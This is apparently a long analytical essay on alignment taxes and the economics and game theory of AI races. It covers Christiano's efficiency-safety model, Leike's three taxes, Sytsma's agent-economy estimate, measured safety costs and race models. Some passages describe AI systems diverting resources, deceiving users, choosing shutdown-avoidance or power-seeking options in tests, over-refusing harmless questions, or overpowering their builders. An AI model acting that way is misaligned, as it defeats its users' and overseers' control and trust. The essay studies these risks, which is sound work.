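In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano roughly quantifies the choice between a safe system and an efficient one. *Efficiency* compares a system's cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task, so a safe system that costs twice as much has an efficiency of 50%. *Safety* is the share of a system's output that its user keeps. The rest goes to ends the user would not endorse, as when an employee does the job but diverts some of the firm's resources.

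Suppose the best unsafe system produces 100 units and diverts 5 of them, while a safe system produces 90 and diverts none. A user who cares only about their own return picks the unsafe system, because it leaves them with 95 units. If it diverted 20, they would pick the safe one. A well-informed, self-interested user therefore never accepts a diversion larger than the difference in output between the two systems. When that difference is 10%, at most a tenth of the output escapes human control. If the safe system produces only 10 units, users gain by choosing an unsafe system that diverts as many as 89.

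This reasoning fails if users cannot see what a system diverts. A deceptive system looks safe until it acts, so it could win customers even if builders gave up only 1% by choosing the safer system. The reasoning also fails if the harm falls mostly on other people. Christiano also makes an exception for users who share the unsafe system's goals or trade with someone who does.

Small losses can also add up, because resources that people invest unsafely may grow faster than the rest. Suppose unsafe investment starts at 1% of all resources and safe investment grows by 5% a year. If unsafe investment grows at a rate *u*, its share after *t* years is

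0.01 × (1 + *u*)ᵗ ÷ [0.01 × (1 + *u*)ᵗ + 0.99 × 1.05ᵗ].

| Growth of unsafe investment | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% a year (a tenth faster than safe) | 1.05% | 1.1% | About 970 years |
| 50% a year (ten times faster) | 26% | 93% | About 13 years |

In the first case, people have centuries to notice the problem and respond. In the second, if a government took ten years to agree on a rule, a quarter of the economy would by then have a reason to oppose it.

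Christiano estimates that a tenfold boost in productivity would multiply a group's share of influence by 30 to 1,000 each decade. The range is wide because the result depends on the growth rate before the boost. A 4% growth rate would become 40%, which multiplies resources by about 29 in ten years. A 10% return would become 100%, which multiplies them by 1,024.

Christiano thinks there is a good chance that society can handle a 10% gap between safe and unsafe systems, but "pretty unlikely" that it can handle a tenfold one. Informal cooperation could cover a small gap. Engineers generally prefer projects that they think help people, so safe systems would attract slightly better staff and become slightly easier to use. Regulation would only have to make unsafe projects a little harder, and only in the places where they run most efficiently. Handling a very large gap would require most countries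 to give up an enormous advantage at once. Christiano compares this to nuclear disarmament and would be surprised if it succeeded.

These are judgements, not measurements. If they are right, research that raises a safe system's efficiency from 10% to 90% would help far more than raising it from 1% to 10%, because society would probably fail to control the system at either 1% or 10%. Going from 90% to 100% would add little.

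Christiano allows one exception, which he considers unlikely. If AI improved so fast that the first developer could overtake everyone within weeks, a developer whose system was a tenth as efficient might need ten weeks instead of one. That delay would matter only if a rival were close behind.

### Lost performance, development effort and delay

A single efficiency figure combines burdens that affect a developer in different ways. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates three of them. Leike, an alignment researcher, was then at OpenAI, and most of the figures come from the company's work on InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions.

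**Lost performance** means that the aligned system does some task worse than the unaligned one. Researchers usually report it as a drop in test scores. Leike proposes measuring instead how much extra computing the aligned system needs to catch up, which converts the loss into money. If the system has to produce two answers each time and keep the better one, it needs 100% more computing. If it has to produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks, it needs 30% more. (Leike gives 40%, which counts all four answers and not just the three extra ones.)

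**Development effort** covers researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate answers. Leike guesses that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of this expense does not depend on the size of the model, so the fraction shrinks as models grow.

**Delay** is the time between having a trained model and having one that is aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 it was about nine months. By 2022, OpenAI could reduce it to three by reusing code and data. This delay is the *T* of the earlier inequality, so cutting it from nine months to three would let a developer six months ahead of its nearest rival stay ahead. Leike warns that the improvement may not last, because more capable models will eventually need different methods.

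Leike worries more than Christiano about a 10% gap, and suspects that it could be prohibitive in a competitive market. The two judgements are compatible, because Christiano is considering what a society can withstand, rather than a single company as Leike is. A company that spends $90 on computing for a service it sells for $100 makes a profit of $10. If safety raises its costs by 10%, to $99, its profit falls to $1. A rival that skips the precaution still makes $10, so it can invest ten times as much in its next model. A 10% gap in costs can therefore become a tenfold gap in growth, which is the kind of gap that Christiano thinks society would struggle to handle.

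The effect is much weaker if every company has to take the same precaution, because they can all raise their prices to about $109 and customers pay the difference. An industry that acts together may therefore be able to bear a modest safety cost that could ruin a company that voluntarily took the precaution alone.

Leike's market example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released with strict limits on what users could create. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer limits and became more popular. Leike acknowledges that the products differed in other ways, so the limits may not explain the result.

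Developers have reasons to avoid weaker performance and delays even without competitors. Customers pay less for a weaker model, and a delayed model brings in no sales until it is released.

A very large safety cost might be acceptable when developers use AI to do alignment research, because they don't need that AI to attract customers. Suppose the research for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget with an unaligned AI. If aligning the AI adds 1,000% to that, the research still costs only 11% of the budget. Delay would matter more than the expense, because the research has to keep up with progress in AI's abilities.

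### Would agents outperform tools?

Keeping an AI as a tool is one way to make it safer, so whatever people lose by not using an agent is part of what they give up for safety. In a 2016 essay, Gwern argued that this loss would be large, for two separate reasons.

First, people are slow. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, the program can never become more than twice as fast while that person stays involved.

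Human approval causes a larger relative delay as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI works on a task for nine hours and a person then checks the result for one hour. The check adds 11% to the total time. If a later AI works a hundred times faster, it finishes in about five minutes, and the same check makes the task take twelve times as long. Society could probably tolerate the first delay but not the second. The person could check only one task in a hundred, which would bring the average delay back to 11%, but nobody would check the other 99.

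People who check a system's work may also make the results worse. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which humans teamed up with computers. At first the human chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of the human, sometimes because someone clicked on the wrong square. If checking lowers quality, it may provide little safety for what the builder gives up.

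Gwern's second argument is that choosing actions improves learning itself. Suppose a drug is harmless up to some dose and toxic above it, and researchers have 1,024 doses to consider. A system that chooses each test based on earlier results can start in the middle and halve the range every time, so it finds the limit in ten tests. A system that learns from doses someone else picked at random would typically need hundreds. Similar choices arise throughout machine learning, including which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up.

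The essay's best-known example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as strong as a professional. Then it played against itself, trying moves and learning from the results, and became better than any human. Gwern also argues from logic that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

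That argument is about what is possible in the long run and leaves out what it takes to get there. Gwern grants that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing to train. Laws and the fear of rare disasters may also slow their adoption.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputed the second argument. He thought training on fixed data would be hard to beat as a way to turn computing power into intelligence. In his view, even GPT-3.5, the model behind an early version of ChatGPT, was mostly a text predictor, which accounted for 99.9% of the computing, with a light "adapter" on top that turned it into a chatbot. He accepted that people would build useful agents, and he did not claim that humans must always stay involved.

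How much a builder loses by leaving out agency depends on whether Barak or Gwern is right. If Barak is right, a non-agentic design such as Scientist AI could be nearly as intelligent as an agent, and the builder would mainly lose speed in acting on its answers. If Gwern is right, the safe design would also be less intelligent, and its disadvantage would grow on harder problems.

Gwern's economic prediction has come true. *If Anyone Builds It* says companies turned to agents because doing so made business sense and users wanted them. Moonshot, a Chinese company, built its Kimi K2.5 model to divide work among many agents that run at the same time because, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), agents that take hundreds of steps one after another cause "unacceptable latency". A company trying to avoid that delay is unlikely to want its agents to pause for human approval at each step.

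In October 2026, Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and compared it with American models on a test of AI coding agents. In one long project, the model went through 167 rounds of work to teach a simulated human body to walk (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It also found and corrected 36 errors in the calculations for the shoulder muscles.

The spread of agents since 2024 shows that many customers prefer them. But customers can switch between AI services easily, so even a small advantage might win most of the market. Sales therefore don't show whether the advantage is slight or tenfold, which is what matters in Christiano's model.

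Recent models give some support to Gwern's view of where intelligence comes from. The developers of Kimi K2.5 used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, on tasks that involved images. The model then also did better on text-only tests of knowledge and reasoning. According to Maier, Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro substantially more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task. Such training now does more than Barak's word "adapter" suggests.

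Barak's side can still reasonably point out that K3.1 Pro is built on the large predictive model underneath Kimi K3, and that Moonshot has not published how much computing went into each stage of training. Reinforcement learning also does not always involve acting in the world, since a system can earn rewards for solving written problems. The evidence suggests that a pure predictor would be less capable than today's best models, but it does not show that a well-designed system could never match them.

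### An estimate for the whole economy

Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate the economic loss in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND that compares two imaginary futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers, and firms can make more of these systems by buying computers.

The comparison uses a standard type of economic growth model. Let *Y* be output, *K* capital such as buildings and machines, *Q* the level of technology and *L* the number of human workers. In Tool World,

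*Y* = *K*⁰·³⁵ × (*Q* × *L*)⁰·⁶⁵.

In Agent World, *M* AI agents join the workforce, and each does the work of *w* people:

*Y* = *K*⁰·³⁵ × [*Q* × (*L* + *w* × *M*)]⁰·⁶⁵.

If the agents double the effective workforce while capital and technology stay the same, output is multiplied by 2⁰·⁶⁵, an increase of about 57%. Agents also do research, which raises *Q*. As knowledge accumulates, each further advance takes more research effort. In Tool World that effort has to come from a slowly growing human population, while in Agent World it can also come from additional machines.

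Many of the inputs are guesses. Nobody knows how many workers' worth of agents a given amount of computing power will support, so Sytsma allows for a thousandfold range. An agent might do the work of one person or of ten. The study therefore runs 1,000 simulations, each with a different combination of values.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean economy in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
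|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Agent World's economy grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). By 2045 it is on average about 3.6 times as large. The study also gives this figure as "three times" and "nearly four times", but 3.6 matches its detailed results.

A minority of simulations with explosive growth pull the average up to 3.6, which is higher than a typical simulation would give. An economy that grows at 5.8% for twenty years ends up about 2.1 times as large as one that grows at 2.0%. At the median rate of 4.6%, it ends up about 1.7 times as large. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of the simulations, when agents are inefficient and computing is scarce.

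Two assumptions widen the gap. The first is that AI in Tool World raises output only by helping researchers, so a tool that lets an accountant or a nurse do twice as much work has no direct effect. The second is that tools can raise a researcher's output by at most 90%, while an agent may produce as many ideas as 20 human researchers. Sytsma acknowledges that faster growth in Agent World is unsurprising, since Tool World depends by definition on the size of the human population.

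The study also assumes that developers have solved alignment, so agents do what people want. It therefore estimates what people would lose by giving up *safe* agents. If agents are not safe, some or all of the extra output might serve goals other than people's, and people might lose control of the economy that produces it. The figure of 3.6 is a reason companies and governments will want agents, but it is not evidence that they should build them before alignment is solved.

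Sytsma also estimates that staying in Tool World until 2045 would be justified if the added safety were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual output, depending on how strongly society dislikes risk. Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest, given that the benefit might include preventing human extinction. But the estimate covers only the years to 2045, and the advantage of agents could keep growing after that.

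Delay is also expensive. In the median simulation, having agents start to multiply themselves one year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's output. This helps explain why pressure to hurry could persist even without rivals. But the model contains only one economy, so it doesn't measure how much stronger that pressure becomes when one country fears that another will get there first.

### What researchers have measured

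Studies of existing models measure smaller and more concrete costs. The usual method is to test a model's general abilities before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as

tax = score before safety training − score after it.

A negative result means that the training improved the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing and safety, concludes that the evidence does not justify assuming that a safer system must be less useful.

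Builders can leave some dangerous knowledge out of a model with little extra computing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers searched the training text for suspicious terms, then used a small program to check documents that contained several of them. That program used 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model. The finished models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on biological threats.

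However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt, for example through a search tool. The method guards against misuse but does not affect a model's goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering very large collections of text can be expensive, make mistakes and lower the quality of the data. Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow kinds of behaviour. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so discarding whole documents also removes good material.

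Hacking is harder to separate from useful skills, because finding flaws in software is also part of good programming. Nobody at Moonshot set out to teach K3.1 Pro to attack computers. According to Maier, the skill came from security material in its general training data and from security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before releasing the model but kept ordinary coding tasks. It then compared the result with a version it had trained without the cuts.

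The model had to write working attacks on recently discovered flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The version with its hacking skills intact succeeded in 90.5% of tasks, and the released version in 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored only 33.3%, and a competing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7%.

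The loss of 9.5 points makes the model less useful to attackers, which benefits everyone else, but it also makes the model less useful to people checking their own software for flaws, since it now fails about twice as often. On the test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The released model is therefore competitive, but the cuts may still have lowered its coding score, because Moonshot gave no coding score for the uncut version.

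The benefit was also limited, because a model that completes 81% of such attacks is still a powerful tool for a criminal. When Moonshot released the model, it promised to let anyone download it by 4 November. Lowering the score to 33% might mean removing material that ordinary programmers need, and a builder could give up much more by doing that than by lowering the score the first few points.

Another experiment tried to change a model's behavior rather than its knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that language models learn to misbehave partly from training text about AIs that misbehave. They added invented documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AIs face a tempting choice and act well. Then they gave the models scenarios with two options, one of which would help the AI avoid shutdown, deceive people or gain power.

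Before any further training, an ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time, and a model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. After further training, with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34% and 9%. The second model averaged 45% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 49% for the ordinary model, so the tax by the formula above was 4 points.

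Tice and colleagues call this loss minimal, but it varied between tests. The score on one test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. Adding the documents only during the last 1% of the initial training reduced the average loss to about 2 points and kept most of the benefit. The researchers could not afford to repeat each training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The models were also small, and they were tested on picking the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well as an agent.

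Test scores can miss part of what a builder gives up for safety. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four language models with versions whose ability to refuse requests had been disabled. They asked harmless questions that sound dangerous, as a question about "killing" a computer program might, and had another AI judge which answer was more helpful. They measured the loss by how often the judge preferred the disabled version's answer.

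In most cases the loss was larger in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. Refusals accounted for most of the loss on the hardest set of questions but little of it on the other two. Even when both versions answered, the safety-trained one tended to give less practical detail. A company that tested only in English, or counted only refusals, would therefore underestimate the loss to its customers.

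The study also shows that a small loss of helpfulness can be a bad sign. The model Qwen3 seemed to lose little helpfulness in several languages because its safety training had hardly any effect in them. Unless a developer also measures the gain in safety, it may mistake a precaution that does nothing for one that makes the model safer without making it less helpful.

Alignment can also improve a product. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model had been trained to be helpful, whereas GPT-3 had been trained only to continue text. OpenAI did not have to choose between alignment and sales in this case, and any competitor had a commercial reason to copy the method.

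Customers notice whether a model follows instructions, so the market rewards that part of alignment. They are much less likely to notice whether a developer spent six months looking for hidden goals, or whether a person reviewed an AI's decisions before it carried them out. Nobody has measured how much a developer would give up by taking such precautions with a system more capable than its builders. Leike expects people will need AI to help them judge the work of such systems, and methods for doing that well were still under development in 2022.

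## When would rivals knowingly risk building an unsafe system?

A builder loses less by choosing the safer system than by being killed by an unsafe one. A company that skips a precaution can benefit if the harm falls on customers or neighbours, but not if the system kills its owners along with everyone else.

A strong technical-difficulty claim seems to weaken the competitive-pressure claim. The harder it is to make AI safe, the more likely an unsafe system is to kill whoever builds it, and the less reason anyone has to build one. A company that has found a working safety method also seems to have every reason to use it, since leaving it out would be as deadly as never having found it.

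Several researchers have tested this reasoning with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In their models, whether self-interest stops the race or drives it depends mostly on how bad losing is compared with dying and on what each side expects the other to do.

### A race in which losing is as bad as disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

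*x* − *s*.

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took. Cutting corners can decide the race when *μ* is small, but it gains a team little when *μ* is large, because skill then usually determines the winner.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if enmity is 1. The teams' choices form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick.

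The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Lower enmity and fewer teams make the race safer, as one would expect. The surprise is that knowledge makes it more dangerous.

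If two teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about either team's capability, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point. It also adds a point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team cuts safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/2. A strong team can be more careful because it will probably win. A team with a capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9, so if it wins, it causes a disaster 10% of the time.

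Now suppose the leader learns that its rival's capability is 1.7. The rival will otherwise lose and has nothing to protect, so it drops all its precautions and scores 1.7. To stay ahead, the leader must cut its safety level to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%. Knowledge can also reduce the risk. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.4, a leader that knows only its own capability accepts a 25% risk, while one that knows both takes every precaution.

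On average, knowing each other's strength does more harm than good. When teams know only their own strength, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When they know each other's strength, the winner is reckless if the top two are close, which happens more often. The relative increase in risk grows with *μ*. For these two teams, knowing each other's strength makes disaster a quarter more likely when *μ* is 2 (42% against 33%) and about seven times as likely when *μ* is 10 (9.7% against 1.3%).

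This model produces a dangerous race partly because it assumes that disaster is no worse than losing. A disaster is worth 0 to each team. When enmity is 1, a rival's success is also worth 0, so a team that expects to lose risks nothing by gambling on an unsafe system. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a rival's victory would choose a much lower enmity. The model therefore leaves open why rivals would knowingly risk disaster, and this is hardest to explain in games where disaster can be worse than losing.

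### When winning is fatal too

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three such games. Two players each decide whether to build an AI. A player who builds loses 1, and one who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. If either builds, there is some chance that the AI destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10. The table shows the payoff to one player.

| Chance that building is fatal | Neither builds | You build alone | Rival builds alone | Both build | Your best choice |
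|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (prisoner's dilemma) | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 50% (stag hunt) | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% (suicide race) | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 | Never build |

The first row is an ordinary arms race. Both players would be better off if neither built, but each gains by building whether or not the other does. In the second row, building alone isn't worth the risk, so a player has reason to build only if the rival is building. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each. Waiting for the stag makes sense only for a hunter who trusts the other to wait too.

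In the last row, the puzzle's reasoning is entirely correct. Nobody wants to build the system, so a treaty is unnecessary. Grace compares this case to eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without any agreement because they know it is a bad idea.

With Grace's payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma lasts until the chance of destruction reaches 45%, and building stops making sense altogether at 90%. These thresholds depend on numbers that she made up for illustration, as she points out. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from 2026 by a philosophy teacher, gives a more general rule. Let *W* be the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss if the AI destroys everyone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* puts the change from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt at a probability of

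*W* ÷ (*W* + *D*).

If destruction is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If destruction is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and at 99 times as bad, it is 1%. How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect the threshold, because a player deciding whether to build when the rival refrains is in no danger of losing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a contest between countries for superintelligence is a stag hunt of this kind. They start from their opponents' assumption that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage over all others, including nuclear powers. If so, a country that saw a rival nearing success would have reason to attack its data centres or steal its work. Making the project secure enough to prevent theft would make an attack more likely.

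The same assumption makes losing control more dangerous. A system able to defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. It could gain such a lead only by improving abruptly, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it. Even if it stayed obedient, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning the race would threaten what the winner was trying to protect.

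This argument is aimed at people who want to race for military dominance, and it is weaker against someone who expects slower progress and mostly commercial benefits. In that case rivals have less reason to start a war, but also less reason to fear coming second.

### How much trust does restraint need?

Rivals in a stag hunt may still race, because mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes and each player has to guess which one the other expects. In Katzke and Futerman's example, two countries that both hold back receive 10 each, and two that both race receive 1 each. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives nothing. Holding back is then the better choice for a country that thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of holding back too, so they think even imperfect monitoring could be enough.

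In Grace's stag hunt, a player should hold back only if it is more than 80% confident that the other will too. This threshold is much higher than in the first game because mutual restraint is only slightly better than building alone, whereas in the first game it is enormously better than any other outcome.

The payoffs in the 2026 essay show how the trust required changes with the danger. Suppose that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that destruction is nine times as bad. If *d* is the chance that the winner's AI destroys everyone, a player should hold back if its confidence that the rival will do so is above

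(1 − *d*) ÷ (9 × *d*).

| Chance that the AI destroys everyone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

At 10%, the game is on the verge of becoming a stag hunt, but an agreement would require each side to be completely certain that the other will keep to it. The essay's author notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both lead AI companies, have given probabilities of 10% or more. On these payoffs, someone at the bottom of that range would need to be almost certain that the other side will keep to the agreement.

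Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposing case in 2024. He argued that governments alert enough to fear superintelligence would also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind permanently. He expected any agreement in a close race to be very unstable because each side could easily break out of it. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison because a country under nuclear attack can fire back, whereas one that has held off building superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with.

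*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers that neither side has a reason to defect in a stag hunt if it is sure the other will comply. That is correct, but Ash's point still matters because misplaced trust does more harm to a side that is defenceless. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, then at a 20% risk, the confidence a side needs in the other's compliance before complying itself rises from 44% to 62%.

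Katzke and Futerman themselves describe how a country could rationally decide to build an unsafe system. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence and a 10% chance of ending humanity. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would be as bad for America as extinction. A government concerned only with its own survival would prefer the 10% risk. It would change its mind if inspections convinced it that the chance of China building one was below 10%.

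The prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't always deter rivals from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". Grace's game shows one way this can happen. If one player is certain to build, the chance of destruction is the same whether or not the other joins in, so the harm from destruction counts equally against both choices and doesn't affect which is better. At a 50% risk, joining in is better by 4 points whether extinction is scored as a loss of 10 points or 10 million. A country can escape this reasoning only by changing what its rival does or by making the resulting system safer.

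The people who decide may also value the outcomes differently from the public. One commenter on the 2026 essay wrote that building superintelligence quickly could allow an individual leader to live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A 70-year-old who believes this has less to lose from a fatal mistake than a child does, and may not live to benefit from a slower and safer approach.

### The most optimistic builder decides

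So far both players have agreed about the danger. In practice, developers disagree widely about it, and one who isn't worried can still go ahead even if everyone who is worried holds back.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that someone can take a harmful action even if everyone means well. It considers several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and acts if it seems so. Some estimates are too high and some too low. If the action is in fact harmful, just one person with a high enough estimate will cause the harm.

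If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If ten developers each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With three developers, it is 14%.

A historical example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released some, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits later stripped large areas of farmland.

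The effect comes from the difficulty of judging whether a system is safe, and each additional person who has to judge adds another chance of error. It isn't competition as the competitive-pressure claim describes it, because no one in the model gains by being first or saves money by being careless. A lone builder with the same 5% chance of error would still be in some danger, so the lone-builder test removes only the part of the risk that comes from having more than one builder.

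The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If all ten developers rely on the same test, and it misleads either all of them or none, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 5%, not 40%. It is also uncertain how many developers to count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which applies the curse to AI, cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. If each had a 1% chance of recklessly building a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would do so is 52%. But most of those programmes could never afford to train a leading model, so their chance of building a superintelligence is zero.

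Sensible people can also correct for the problem by asking why nobody else has acted and treating that restraint as evidence that the action is a mistake. In a version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, one person acting alone should go ahead whenever they estimate that the action's value is above zero. With four people, each should wait until their estimate is at least as large as the typical error. Sharing evidence would help too, although rivals have commercial and military reasons to keep theirs secret.

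The curse can also prevent useful actions. If a treaty needs every country's approval, a single overly pessimistic government can block it. Letting one person defy the majority is also sometimes good, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues. The paper notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. This weakens the general case for conformity more than the case for conformity on AI, because people can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

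### What newer models change

The result about knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice* depends on the best score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two countries have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) ÷ [*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)].

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99% when it is 50.

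Under most conditions, a more decisive race is more dangerous, because a small reduction in safety is more likely to secure victory. Knowing the rival's capability raises the risk only in highly decisive races, where the decisiveness parameter *m* is above about 6 in the main example. In less decisive races, this knowledge reduces the risk. A leader with a close rival can't guarantee victory by dropping its precautions, so it keeps more of them, and countries that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less.

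Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. Once the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, they spent heavily and published less. In 1945 they tested the bomb although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

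If the same pattern holds for AI, the pressure to cut corners will grow as developers become more certain how to reach superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In its model too, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more feasible.

Models also differ in whose precautions determine the risk. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser runs risky tests too, so the overall risk depends on both countries. Each country then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but controls only part of the danger, so both become less careful. With the earlier values (two teams, an enmity of 1, a *μ* of 2 and nobody knowing any capabilities), the chance of disaster rises from 0% to 50% if the two countries'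 precautions count equally and luck plays no part.

Grace tried the opposite assumption, that one side can use part of the other's safety research. In one of her examples, an AI built carelessly has only a 7% chance of destroying everyone, and the rival spends nothing on safety. A player who puts everything into safety is sure to lose the race, but half of that work protects the rival's system. This roughly halves the chance of destruction, a reduction that is worth more in her model than an even chance of winning. The player should therefore go as slowly as possible, but only if the rival uses the research.

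*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which knowledge grows over time. Each country can deploy a technology now or wait until it understands it better. A country that is far behind, or only mildly hostile, waits unless it catches up. A country that is bitterly hostile and only slightly behind gambles on an unsafe version, because it will probably lose otherwise. If that country catches up, the race becomes safer, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a close race is the most dangerous kind. The results differ because countries in the newer model can gain by waiting.

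In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants behaved somewhat like these frustrated laggards, choosing unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done, and their general willingness to take risks did not fully explain their choices. This laboratory experiment supports the claim that competition changes how people treat a given risk, but nobody's life was at stake, so it is weak evidence of how people would act if they expected to die.

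Roussel and colleagues address that case directly by letting loss of control be worse than defeat. Each of two countries either pauses, which is safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Four situations are possible:

- **Preemption:** Both countries race because they fear defeat more than catastrophe. This is most common when they are nearly level.
- **Trust:** Both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will race. This is the stag hunt.
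- **Subversion:** The leader pauses, and the country behind it races in the hope of overtaking it.
- **Safe harmony:** Both pause because the catastrophe would be so costly.

The first and last situations already appear in *Racing to the Precipice*. The other two arise because Roussel and colleagues count extinction as worse than losing and assume that countries must either race or stop completely. They fix the risk of racing at 15%, based on surveys of experts. A government that put the risk at 1% would have to consider the catastrophe far worse before it paused than one that accepted the 15% figure.

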